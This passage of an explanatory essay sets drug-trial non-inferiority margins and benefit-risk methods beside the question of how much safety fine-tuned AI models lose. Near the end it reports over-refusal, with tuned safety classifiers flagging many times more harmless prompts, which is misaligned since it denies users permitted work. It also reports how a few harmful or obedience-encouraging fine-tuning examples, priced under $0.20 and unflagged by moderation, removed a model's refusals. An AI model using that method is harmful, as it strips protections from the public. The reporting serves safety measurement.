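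Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated how often this might happen in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*. Each series began with an effective drug that beat a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which new drugs had to keep half of the comparator's effect. The researchers ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions and counted a drug as ineffective if it had almost no advantage over a placebo.

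Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed constant. Even with small trials and mostly weak new drugs, at most 6% of the series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The researchers then assumed that the drugs worked only in some patients, and that these patients became steadily scarcer in later trials. The highest rate of such approvals rose to 16.3%, and larger trials did not solve the problem. The rate reached 23% in one set of series where the new drugs also tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty in the old drug's effect, nearly half of the series led to such an approval in the worst case.

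Ineffective drugs were also more likely to get through when the first trial had overestimated the original drug's effect, because every later margin depended on that estimate.

The margins used in real trials may be too wide to prevent a decline. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined 174 non-inferiority trials. They assumed that 69% of new treatments were at least slightly worse than their comparators, then calculated what share of the treatments that passed would be worse. The median across trials was 56%. This result depends heavily on the assumption, which may be too pessimistic, because new treatments in completed trials have done slightly better than their comparators on average. The calculation also counts a treatment as worse however small the loss. Still, it shows that many margins exclude few inferior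 treatments.

The risk is greatest where manufacturers release many similar products. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that makers of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, often used wide margins and tested new models only against earlier ones. A safer approach is to tie each margin to the placebo trials of the original treatment, as *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs. For fine-tuning, this would mean comparing each new version with the released model rather than with the customer's previous version.

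### Why keep half?

The usual requirement to keep half of the effect comes from trials of heart drugs. The FDA explains that these drugs often have small effects, so losing much of the benefit would be unacceptable, and that a stricter requirement would make many trials too large to run.

The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. If the two drugs in the worked example are equally good and the company wants a 90% chance of passing, it would need about 700 patients per group for a margin of 7 points, 2,700 for 3.5 points and 11,000 for 1.75 points. The 1.75-point margin would preserve three-quarters of the effect.

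The 2005 European guideline rejects margins based on a fraction of the comparator's effect, because a large effect does not make a large loss unimportant. If an antibiotic cures 80% of patients with an infection that only 10% survive untreated, preserving half of its effect would allow a new antibiotic to cure just 45%, which no doctor would accept. The guideline also treats the size of the trial as irrelevant to the margin, because a loss matters just as much to patients whether or not it is easy to measure.

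The FDA departs from the 50% convention for some drugs. It usually sets M2 at 10 to 15 percentage points for antibiotics because they have such large effects. It is stricter when treatment failure has irreversible results, such as death, and more lenient when the new drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. The American government also stated in 1995 that a new treatment must be as effective as approved ones if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is contagious with serious consequences for people other than the patient.

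These considerations are sensible, but they do not produce a specific number. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and that the agency did not redefine it in the final version. The European objection is persuasive on the main point. A preserved fraction can help show that a drug still works, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining loss is acceptable to patients.

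### Europe's new draft

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) would replace the 2005 guideline and an older paper on changing a trial's objective. It separates three purposes for a non-inferiority comparison and would require companies to justify the margin for each.

The first purpose is to show that a drug works at all, which the agency calls absolute efficacy. Here the draft accepts preserving a fraction of the comparator's effect in case that effect has shrunk, an approach the 2005 guideline had rejected. If the comparator's effect is 13 points with an interval of 10 to 16, the largest possible margin is 10 points, and preserving 60% of the effect reduces the margin to 4. Companies may also use the synthesis method for this purpose if they can justify it.

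The second purpose is to show relative efficacy, meaning that the new drug is not unacceptably worse than the old one. A fraction alone is not enough for this. The company must explain what the loss would mean for patients, drawing on earlier trials and, where evidence is sparse, advice from experts or patient representatives. If no feasible trial could rule out an important loss, the agency wants the company to say so rather than choose a margin it can meet.

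The third is non-inferior safety, meaning that a drug does not increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. The 2005 guideline mentioned that companies could set margins for safety but gave little advice on how to do so. The draft covers comparisons of risk profiles, and the comparator can be another drug, a placebo or no treatment. Companies would have to justify the margin on medical grounds as an acceptable increase in risk. The draft does not give a general figure or formula for the margin.

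It also restricts trade-offs between different kinds of benefit. A company cannot justify a wider margin by saying it expects its drug to be safer or more convenient. The company must first demonstrate the advantage, which the regulator can then weigh against the loss in the overall benefit-risk assessment. The FDA's guidance is more permissive and allows a larger M2 for a drug shown to have an important advantage.

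Dissolving stents show why expected advantages are poor grounds for a wider margin. Their designers hoped they would cause fewer late blood clots and let patients stop anti-clotting medicine sooner. According to the review of heart trials, such advantages may turn out not to exist, and the devices may even do worse than ordinary stents.

Passing the test would not guarantee approval under the draft guideline, because assessors would still consider the quality of the trial and all the other evidence. The draft also strongly discourages choosing or changing a margin after seeing the results. Consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and the agency's page still listed the guideline as a draft in August.

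### Limits on heart risk for diabetes drugs

The FDA's 2016 guidance does not cover safety, but in 2008 the agency set numerical limits on cardiovascular harm from drugs that lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. A year earlier, in the New England Journal of Medicine, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski had combined 42 trials of one such drug, rosiglitazone, and found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%). People with diabetes already have a high risk of heart disease, so a drug that controlled their blood sugar could still do more harm than good.

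The 2008 guidance asked companies to compare the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, between patients on the new drug and a control group. The result was a risk ratio, where 1 means no difference and 1.3 means a 30% higher risk. The next step depended on the upper end of its 95% interval:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
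| 1.8 or higher | The company needed more evidence, usually from a large trial, before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run a trial afterwards to show that the figure was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally did not need another trial for this purpose |

A drug could therefore reach patients on fairly weak evidence of safety, as long as the company kept collecting data. The FDA also said that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8.

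These limits did not come from M1 and M2. When the comparator is a placebo, it has no benefit to preserve, so regulators have to decide directly how much extra risk is tolerable. They also have to consider how many events a company can realistically observe. For a 90% chance of passing with a harmless drug, the approximate number of events needed is:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln R)²

R is the limit on the risk ratio, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives about 120 events for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for a limit of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a company would need about 6,000 patient-years of follow-up for the first limit and 30,000 for the second. At that event rate, a true ratio of 1.3 would mean 6 extra events a year for every 1,000 patients.

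The resulting trials were very large. The trial of saxagliptin enrolled 16,492 patients and found a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.12. The drug easily met the limit of 1.3, but 3.5% of patients taking it were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. Heart failure was not part of the main measure, so this new harm did not affect whether the drug met the limit. In 2016 the FDA added a warning about heart failure to the labels of saxagliptin and a related drug, alogliptin.

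Other trials found unexpected benefits. In a trial of 7,020 patients with heart disease, empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The FDA later approved it to prevent such deaths. In a trial of 9,340 patients, liraglutide reduced major cardiovascular events by 13%. Doctors might have learned about these benefits much later if the FDA had not required companies to look for harm.

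A single trial could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the trials could also delay useful drugs. In February 2013 the FDA declined to approve insulin degludec without data from a dedicated heart trial, although European regulators had just approved it. The company started a trial of 7,637 patients, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2015 on the basis of early results, after American patients had waited more than two years. The final results showed no sign of the suspected harm, with a ratio of 0.91 and an interval of 0.78 to 1.06.

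In 2018 an FDA advisory committee voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring heart-safety trials for new diabetes drugs. The agency withdrew the 2008 guidance that required them in March 2020, noting that the completed trials had not found an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes, the concern that had prompted it. The agency proposed a broader safety requirement in a new draft, under which companies would observe patients on the drug for at least 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and include at least 500 people with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with heart disease and 600 aged over 65.

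The new approach covers more kinds of patients and harms, but it measures heart risk much less precisely. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 4,000 patient-years would yield about 80 events on the drug. An equally large control group would bring the total to about 160, far fewer than the 610 needed to meet the old limit of 1.3.

### Tofacitinib: a drug that missed its margin

Tofacitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis. When the FDA approved it in 2012, the agency required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to run a long-term safety trial comparing it with TNF blockers, an established group of injected arthritis drugs. Pfizer had to rule out a risk of major cardiovascular events 1.8 times as high as with TNF blockers, and the same ratio for cancer.

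The trial enrolled 4,362 patients aged 50 or over who had at least one additional risk factor for heart disease. One-third received the standard dose of tofacitinib, one-third received twice that dose and one-third received a TNF blocker. Researchers followed them for a median of four years and published the main results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022:

| Harm | Tofacitinib, both doses | TNF blockers | Ratio of risks | 95% interval |
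|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.33 | 0.91 to 1.94 |
| Cancer, excluding common skin cancers | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.48 | 1.04 to 2.09 |

Tofacitinib failed both tests because the upper ends of the intervals were above 1.8. An ordinary test for a difference would have found a significant increase in cancer but not in cardiovascular events, because the interval for those events includes 1. Pfizer could then have reported no significant increase in heart risk, but under the reversed hypotheses the same uncertainty counted against the drug.

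The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show how much of the difference came from tofacitinib causing harm and how much from TNF blockers preventing it. That distinction matters for understanding the drug, but it matters less to a patient choosing between the two treatments. Tofacitinib was associated with about 8 more cardiovascular events and 13 more cancers per 1,000 patients than TNF blockers over the trial.

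In September 2021, after reviewing the results, the FDA strengthened the warnings about heart attacks, strokes, cancer, blood clots and death. It also restricted tofacitinib to patients for whom at least one TNF blocker had failed or caused intolerable side effects. It applied similar restrictions to two other arthritis drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib, because they work in a similar way, although neither had been through an equivalent trial. European regulators advised in 2022 that patients aged 65 or over, smokers and people at higher risk of heart disease or cancer should take such drugs only if they had no suitable alternative. Tofacitinib stayed on the market in the US and Europe because regulators judged that its benefits still outweighed its risks for patients with fewer options.

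## Can benefits and harms be put on one scale?

A margin limits one kind of loss at a time. When regulators kept tofacitinib on the market, they also had to weigh extra cancers and heart attacks against relief from arthritis, and the margins gave them no way to do this. Several methods try to make such comparisons numerically. The simplest counts patients. More ambitious methods combine all the benefits and harms in a single score, or use patients' choices to estimate how much risk they would accept.

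### Counting patients

The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many patients must take a drug, instead of the comparator, for one more to benefit. The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many must take it for one more to suffer a particular harm.

NNT = 1 ÷ (share who benefit on the drug − share who benefit on the comparator)

NNH = 1 ÷ (share harmed on the drug − share harmed on the comparator)

The European figures for vandetanib, the thyroid cancer drug, give these results:

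| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib | Difference | Patients treated for one extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrank substantially | 13% | 45% | 32 points | NNT = 3.1 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% | 8.8 points | NNH = 11.4 |
| Severe events linked to a disturbed heart rhythm | 1.0% | 13.4% | 12.4 points | NNH = 8.1 |
| Severe infections | 36.4% | 49.8% | 13.4 points | NNH = 7.5 |

These numbers are easy to picture and prevent a common misunderstanding about relative risk. A drug that halves a 20% risk has an NNT of 10, while one that halves a 0.2% risk has an NNT of 1,000, although an advertiser could say both cut the risk by 50%.

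Some doctors divide the number needed to harm by the number needed to treat. For vandetanib and severe heart events the ratio is 2.6, which means the drug shrinks 2.6 tumours for each severe heart event it causes. But this ratio gives equal weight to a shrunken tumour and a heart event, and it would still be 2.6 if every heart event were fatal.

An NNH also means little without the length of follow-up. Over about four years, tofacitinib was associated with 13 more cancers per 1,000 patients than the older drugs, an NNH of 77. If those cancers appeared at a steady rate, the NNH for a single year would be about 300. Some benefits do not fit the formula at all, because it only works for outcomes that a patient either has or lacks. Vandetanib, for example, delayed the progression of the cancer by about 11 months.

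Uncertainty is also awkward to express as a number needed to harm (NNH), the number of harmful requests for each extra harmful answer. The hospital group's tuned model had a safety loss of 1 percentage point, an NNH of 100, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.4 points. At the upper end, the model gives one extra harmful answer for every 42 harmful requests. At the lower end, tuning prevents one harmful answer in every 250 requests. Between the two, the NNH grows to infinity as the loss approaches zero. Few readers could make sense of that range, so it is better to give the interval in percentage points.

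The hospital's figures also have different denominators. Its gain of 8 points means one more correctly coded note in every 12.5, but the safety loss is per harmful request. Both of vandetanib's figures are per patient treated, so they can at least be compared side by side. To do the same for the coding model, the provider would need to know how many harmful requests arrive for each note.

### Scores and weights

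Multi-criteria decision analysis deals with severity by giving every effect a weight. The method scores each option on each benefit and harm, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results. Suppose assessors want to compare two invented arthritis drugs on three criteria:

| Criterion | Worst and best realistic results | Drug A | Drug B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
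| Patients whose arthritis improves | 40% to 70% | 64% | 52% | 80 | 40 |
| Patients with a serious infection | 5% to 0% | 3% | 1% | 40 | 80 |
| Patients with nausea | 40% to 0% | 20% | 12% | 50 | 70 |

A value function turns each result into a score from 0 (the worst realistic result) to 100 (the best). The functions here are straight lines. Drug A's 64% is 24 percentage points above the worst result, on a range of 30, so it scores 80. A curve is sometimes more realistic. For example, walking another 100 metres matters more to someone who can barely leave the house than to someone who already walks a kilometre.

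Next, the assessors choose swing weights. They imagine a drug with the worst result on every criterion and ask which one they would most like to swing from worst to best. Suppose they choose improvement in arthritis and give that swing 100 points. They think that eliminating a 5% risk of serious infection is worth 60 points, and eliminating a 40% risk of nausea is worth 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The overall scores are:

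- Drug A: 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 62
- Drug B: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 58

A second panel has the same data but is more worried about infections. It gives the first two swings 100 points each and nausea 50, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Drug A now scores 58 and drug B scores 62.

Neither panel is unreasonable. The first panel's weights imply that preventing one serious infection is worth as much as 3.6 extra patients improving, and the second panel's imply 6. If nausea keeps its weight of 0.2, the ranking changes at about 4.7 patients. Doctors would probably find it easier to debate how many improved patients are worth one prevented infection than whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4.

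The weights also depend on the ranges. If the range for infections went up to 10%, drug A would score 70 and drug B 90, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 20. The panel would have to double the weight on infections, relative to the other weights, to express the same opinion. People who rate how important infections are without looking at the range will get the weight wrong.

Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one effect does not depend on the others. This fails if patients would tolerate nausea from a drug that works but not from one that doesn't.

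### Trying thousands of weightings

If people can't agree on the weights, analysts can use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, scores the options with each set and reports how often each option comes first.

If every possible weighting is equally likely, drug B wins 67% of the time and drug A 33%. Many of those weightings are absurd, such as those in which nausea counts for more than everything else combined. Suppose the experts can agree only that the swing in improvement matters at least as much as the swing in infections, which matters at least as much as the swing in nausea. Among weightings that respect this order, drug A wins 86% of the time. So even with random weights, the result depends heavily on which weightings the analyst allows.

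The method can also show what priorities would lead someone to prefer each drug. When all weightings are allowed, those that favour A give improvement an average weight of 0.61, and those that favour B give it 0.19. A regulator who thinks 0.19 is far too low for the main purpose of an arthritis drug has a reason to doubt B's 67%.

The full analysis varies the drugs' effects as well as the weights, because trial results are uncertain. If 1,000 patients had taken each drug and the first panel's weights stayed fixed, drug A would score higher than drug B in only a little over three-quarters of the draws, so its lead of 62 to 58 could easily be due to chance.

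### Working out weights from patients' choices

Patients can supply the weights instead of a panel of experts. In a discrete choice experiment, they repeatedly choose between hypothetical treatments whose benefits and harms vary from one question to the next. One question might compare a treatment that helps 60% of patients and gives 3% a serious infection with one that helps 50% and gives 1% a serious infection. Patients' choices reveal how they trade one effect for another, even though few could say directly how many points an infection is worth.

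Researchers fit a model to the answers. Suppose that for the arthritis drugs the result is:

value = 0.05 × improvement − 0.25 × serious infection − 0.02 × nausea

Each effect is in percentage points. In the model, the chance that a patient chooses drug A over drug B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's value minus B's. When the two values are equal, the chance is 50%.

The maximum acceptable risk is the added risk that exactly cancels out a benefit. Drug A helps 12 more patients in every 100 than drug B, so:

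maximum acceptable risk = 12 × 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 percentage points of serious infection

Drug A adds 2 points of infection risk, which would seem acceptable if infection were its only harm. But it also causes nausea in 8 more patients per 100, a harm of 8 × 0.02 = 0.16. Subtracting that from the benefit of 0.6 lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 1.76 points, which drug A exceeds. The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum acceptable benefit. Drug A would have to help 13.2 more patients per 100 to justify its extra infections and nausea.

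The average respondent therefore slightly prefers drug B. But the model predicts that 48.5% of choices would still be for drug A, so a regulator who relied on the average would ignore nearly half of the predicted choices.

Researchers can combine these values with trial results to get a sum weighted by patients' preferences. *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* did this for epilepsy drugs. The researchers used interviews and ranking exercises with patients and a discussion group of doctors to identify the outcomes that mattered most. They then ran a discrete choice experiment on those outcomes and combined the results with clinical trial data to estimate each drug's expected value to patients.

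### A weight-loss device that missed its targets

The best-known regulatory use of such a study involved devices for treating obesity. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The FDA's device centre wanted evidence it could use in approval decisions, and the researchers describe the survey as the first designed for that purpose.

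Respondents chose between hypothetical devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates the highest risk of death patients would accept for a given weight loss, and the smallest weight loss they would accept for a given risk. For a device with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of total body weight and keep it off for five years.

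At about the same time, the FDA was reviewing the Maestro, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to reduce appetite. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the agency's summary of the evidence. The main trial assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham device. It measured success by excess weight, meaning the weight a person carries beyond what would give them a BMI of 25.

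| Measure after 12 months | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of excess weight, compared with the sham group | More than 10 points, with the whole 95% interval above 10 | 8.5 points (interval 3.1 to 13.9) |
| Device patients who lost at least 20% of their excess weight | At least 55% | 52.5% |
| Device patients who lost at least 25% of their excess weight | At least 45% | 38.3% |
| Serious adverse events due to the device, its implantation or the therapy | Below 15% | 3.7% (interval 1.4 to 7.9) |

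The device missed all its effectiveness targets, but it worked better than the sham and met the safety target. At 18 months the difference in weight loss had grown to 13.5 points. That result is less reliable because only 72% of the device group and 55% of the sham group were still in the study, and those who left may have had worse results.

The FDA approved the Maestro in January 2015. Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, reported that the agency had considered the trial, its advisory panel's recommendations and the survey. The agency said the survey showed that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to provide. The manufacturer had to follow at least 100 patients for five more years.

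RTI International's *Patient preferences considered* calls this the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device. RTI helped run the survey, so it had an interest in the claim. Gebben, in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, a training talk for the FDA, makes the more modest claim that the agency considered the study in its assessment. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether the FDA would have refused the device without the survey.

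The survey's example also assumes more weight loss than the device caused in the trial. The average participant in the trial had a BMI of 40.9, so excess weight made up about 39% of body weight. On that basis, the device group lost roughly 9.5% of total body weight, close to the 10% in the survey's example. But the sham group lost 6.2% without the therapy, probably because everyone in the trial received coaching on diet and exercise, so the device itself accounted for only about 3.3 points.

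The trial also had no data beyond 18 months, whereas the example assumed that the weight loss would last five years. The trial was far too small to show that the risk of death was as low as 1 in 10,000. Nobody died, but only 157 people received the working device, so the true risk could have been as high as about 1.9%. The FDA would have needed other evidence, perhaps from similar operations, to know which point on the survey's scale applied to the Maestro.

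The FDA has since changed how much benefit it requires from weight-loss devices, in guidance issued in March 2026. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the agency no longer ties the required effectiveness to a device's level of risk. Every device must now beat its comparator by the same 5% margin, whether it is a low-risk mouthpiece or a riskier balloon in the stomach. The FDA considers separately whether the risks are tolerable, using tables that set weight loss against adverse events.

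### How often regulators use these methods

Preference studies have influenced only a few known decisions. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reported that, by about 2020, five completed FDA decisions on marketing a device had included such evidence. It attributed the low number partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study.

FDA has tried to reduce that uncertainty with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), which became final on 30 March 2026 and replaced its 2016 guidance. The new guidance covers devices from early design to enforcement after they reach the market, but companies do not have to submit preference studies or follow the recommendations.

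Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* describes two real cases from the updated guidance. In one, a manufacturer wanted permission for patients to use a dialysis machine at home without a caregiver present. It surveyed 142 patients with the threshold technique, in which researchers change the risk or the benefit step by step until a person switches to the other option. The patients would accept more risk for easier access to treatment, and the FDA cleared the new use. In the other case, a survey of parents determined the main measure of effectiveness in a trial of ear tubes for children. Despite these cases, the law firm considers the FDA's record of relying on preference studies limited.

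The guidance also warns that a study may carry little weight if it leaves out an important benefit or risk, and that companies should generally not extrapolate beyond the levels they asked about. For example, if the highest risk of death in a survey was 1%, a company cannot tell from the answers whether patients would accept 3%.

There is no final equivalent for medicines yet. FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026) is a draft from the ICH, the international body that wrote the common dossier format. The ICH endorsed the draft in November 2025, and the FDA released it for comment in February 2026. ISPOR's *ICH E22*, a conference session outline, gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version. The draft supports using preference studies to measure how much risk patients would accept, especially when a treatment has rare but life-threatening side effects.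 Under the draft, these studies do not replace evidence of safety and efficacy.

Weighted scores have even less official standing. In its drug guidance, FDA accepts that a combined analysis may help when the trade-offs are complex, but considers the output "typically not useful in isolation".

### Objections to a single score

One common error is double counting. Suppose the second panel adds a fourth criterion, the ability to work, and gives it 50 points. Patients can work more because their arthritis has improved, so drug A again scores 80 and drug B scores 40. The totals become 61.7 for A and 58.3 for B, so A now ranks above B although nobody has learned anything new about either drug. Analysts can avoid this by mapping how the effects are related and keeping only one measure of each. The FDA asks companies to state clearly when several endpoints measure the same benefit or risk. This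 reduces the problem, but somebody still has to decide whether the ability to work is a separate benefit.

Critics also complain of false precision. A score of 62 looks like a measurement, but it depends on rough judgements and uncertain data. Preference studies have a further weakness, because people choosing between imaginary treatments risk nothing and may choose differently in a clinic. Supporters reply that analysts can show how the result changes under other assumptions. In the arthritis example, the break-even point of about 4.7 patients improved per infection is more useful than either drug's score. A regulator who is sure that avoiding one infection is worth more than improving 4.7 patients can choose drug B without settling on an exact weight. If reasonable people disagree about the choice, the analysis at least shows that they disagree about whether the weight should be above or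 below 4.7.

The hardest problem is deciding whose weights to use. Doctors, patients and relatives may value the same effects differently, and the draft E22 guideline warns against substituting doctors' or caregivers' preferences for those of patients. Patients also disagree with one another, and those with a severe form of a disease may be more or less willing to take risks than those with a mild form. Ho and colleagues used these differences to argue for approving devices that only risk-tolerant patients would want, since everyone else can decline them.

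That argument works when the person who accepts the risk also bears it. With the ear tubes, parents were already choosing for their children, but a fine-tuning customer would choose for strangers, and a survey of customers would not show what risk those strangers would accept.

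## What do customers gain from fine-tuning, and how much safety is lost?

Whether a customer's gain justifies the risk to other people depends on the size of each. Researchers have measured both many times, but mostly on small open models, whose weights anyone can download and train.

### How much better tuned models get

Small models often gain a lot from fine-tuning on example answers. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) of IBM taught a model to recognise questions that are too ambiguous to answer. For example, a chatbot that has just described two credit cards should ask which one a customer means by "this card". They tuned a model with 3 billion weights on 3,509 examples, and its accuracy on 383 test cases rose from 64.8% to 96.6%. GPT-4o scored 79.4%, the best result among models given only written instructions. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1%, because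 it often asked for clarification when the conversation had already made the meaning clear.

Tuning on rewards can improve a model beyond what tuning on examples achieves. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes a model that learned to build small applications such as games. Its pass rate was 9% before tuning, 27% after tuning on examples and 41% after further tuning on rewards. But tuning on rewards lowered the pass rate from 32% to 24% in tools, one of the six categories, so a model's average can rise while it gets worse at part of the customer's task. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), tuning on rewards raised the task scores of two small models by 35% to 65%.

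The gain tends to shrink as the starting model improves. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that tuning raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' queries. A 4-billion-parameter model was already good at such decisions and gained little, except in the business areas that its training data covered. Tuning also could not supply knowledge that a model lacked. Frontier models are far larger, so their customers may have less to gain.

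### Better than what?

The fine-tuned IBM model scored 31.8 points higher than its untuned version, but only 17.2 points higher than GPT-4o with good instructions. The smaller gain is what matters for approval, because the customer could have had the rest of the improvement by using GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

Whether fine-tuning shows a gain or a loss can depend on which model the tuned one is compared with. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, tuned a model to recognise posts from an anxiety forum and scored it with F1, a measure that rewards finding the right posts and penalises false alarms. The tuned model scored 0.812, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Neither commercial model had been trained on the task. Similarly, the tuned essay scorer in *When Rubrics Change* (2026) roughly matched GPT-5-mini but was less accurate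 than GPT-5 (47% against 53%).

Sometimes the best alternative to fine-tuning is to give an ordinary model the right documents. *MedMeta* (2026) compared a medically tuned model with a general one at writing conclusions for reviews of medical research. The tuned model did better without the source material, but its advantage was not significant when both models had it. In contrast, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that tuning helped a small model answer American medical licensing questions, while textbook passages did not significantly help. A provider therefore can't know the best alternative in advance and has to try several.

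The best alternative also changes over time. The application-building model beat GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by the time the paper came out in August 2026. A new release can eliminate a customer's gain from fine-tuning, but any safety loss in the tuned model remains.

### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

In drug trials, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood sugar is one, and relying on it can be dangerous. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but was linked to heart attacks. A benchmark score is also a surrogate, since the hospital group wants prompt payment and fewer denied claims and hopes accuracy on 1,000 test notes will predict them.

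Huynh and Pham showed how a surrogate can mislead. In their data, 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a close variant, so a model could score well by looking for that word. When they deleted condition names from all the posts, the tuned model's score fell by 25 points, to 0.559. GPT-5.6 Luna, which the tuned model had slightly outscored before the deletion, lost less than 9 points and led by 16, at 0.720. This matters because a screening tool is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition. Tuning probably taught the model to rely on the word, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

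Other tuned models also lose some or all of their advantage outside their benchmarks. The model in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) led frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark but by only 7.4 on real data. Much of its advantage came from using the required categories and format. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), small models tuned to detect unsafe prompts beat a much larger untuned model by up to 7.8 points on familiar data. They lost to it on two of three unfamiliar datasets, and on one of those, most of the small models flagged 10 to 23 times as many harmless prompts as the larger model did.

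The hospital group's test has the same weakness. Its held-back notes come from the same clinics and expert coders as its training notes, so the 8-point gain could shrink when the group buys another hospital.

### From ten harmful examples to ordinary data

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to the safety problem in 2023 with experiments they summarised in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made it answer most harmful requests, including requests for malware and bomb instructions, which the examples had not covered. The team then wrote examples that only encouraged the model to obey its user. Moderation tools did not flag them, but training on 10 to 100 of them had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also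 weakened refusals, though less severely.

Cao and colleagues have since measured how often fine-tuning on harmless data raises a model's harmful-response rate. The rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of their 138 tuned models. It rose that much in all 21 of the main runs that used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, with a median rise of 22 points. Narrow task data rarely caused such a large rise, but mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points.

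The loss of safety also depended on the training method. Most of these runs used LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. On general data, LoRA raised one Llama model's rate from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, while training all the weights raised it to between 54% and 84%. In a sample of runs that ended with weaker refusals, the rate typically rose by 22 percentage points, 9 of them in the first eighth of the training.

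### Accuracy and harm across a training run

Studies like these usually fix the length of training in advance and don't check whether the model has improved at the task, whereas a customer would keep training until the model was useful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada therefore measured accuracy and safety together in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026).

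They tuned four open models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. They used five harmless datasets:

- GSM8K: school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- Science10k: science questions with explanations
- ARC: multiple-choice school science questions, which the model answers with a single letter
- BoolQ: true-or-false questions about a passage
- Alpaca: general instructions, which have no single correct answer

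The researchers trained every model on every dataset with each of four LoRA settings, for five epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch, they measured accuracy on tasks whose answers could be marked right or wrong, and sent the model 1,840 harmful prompts from four safety benchmarks. They used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to judge the replies.

Accuracy rose throughout training for nearly all models and tasks, though by less in the two larger models. The rate of harmful responses generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. By the end, both larger models were about as safe as before tuning. The middle-sized Qwen model, which had started with a rate of 27%, usually became safer. Only the smallest Llama model ended up more harmful on average. A customer would probably choose the final version because it was generally the most accurate, so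 a provider that tested only after the first epoch could overestimate the loss of safety.

Nobody has explained the recovery, and it does not always happen. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also trained models for five epochs, on general instruction data. In all four combinations of model and dataset, harm rose sharply and then stayed high or kept rising.

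### Judges that mistake nonsense for harm

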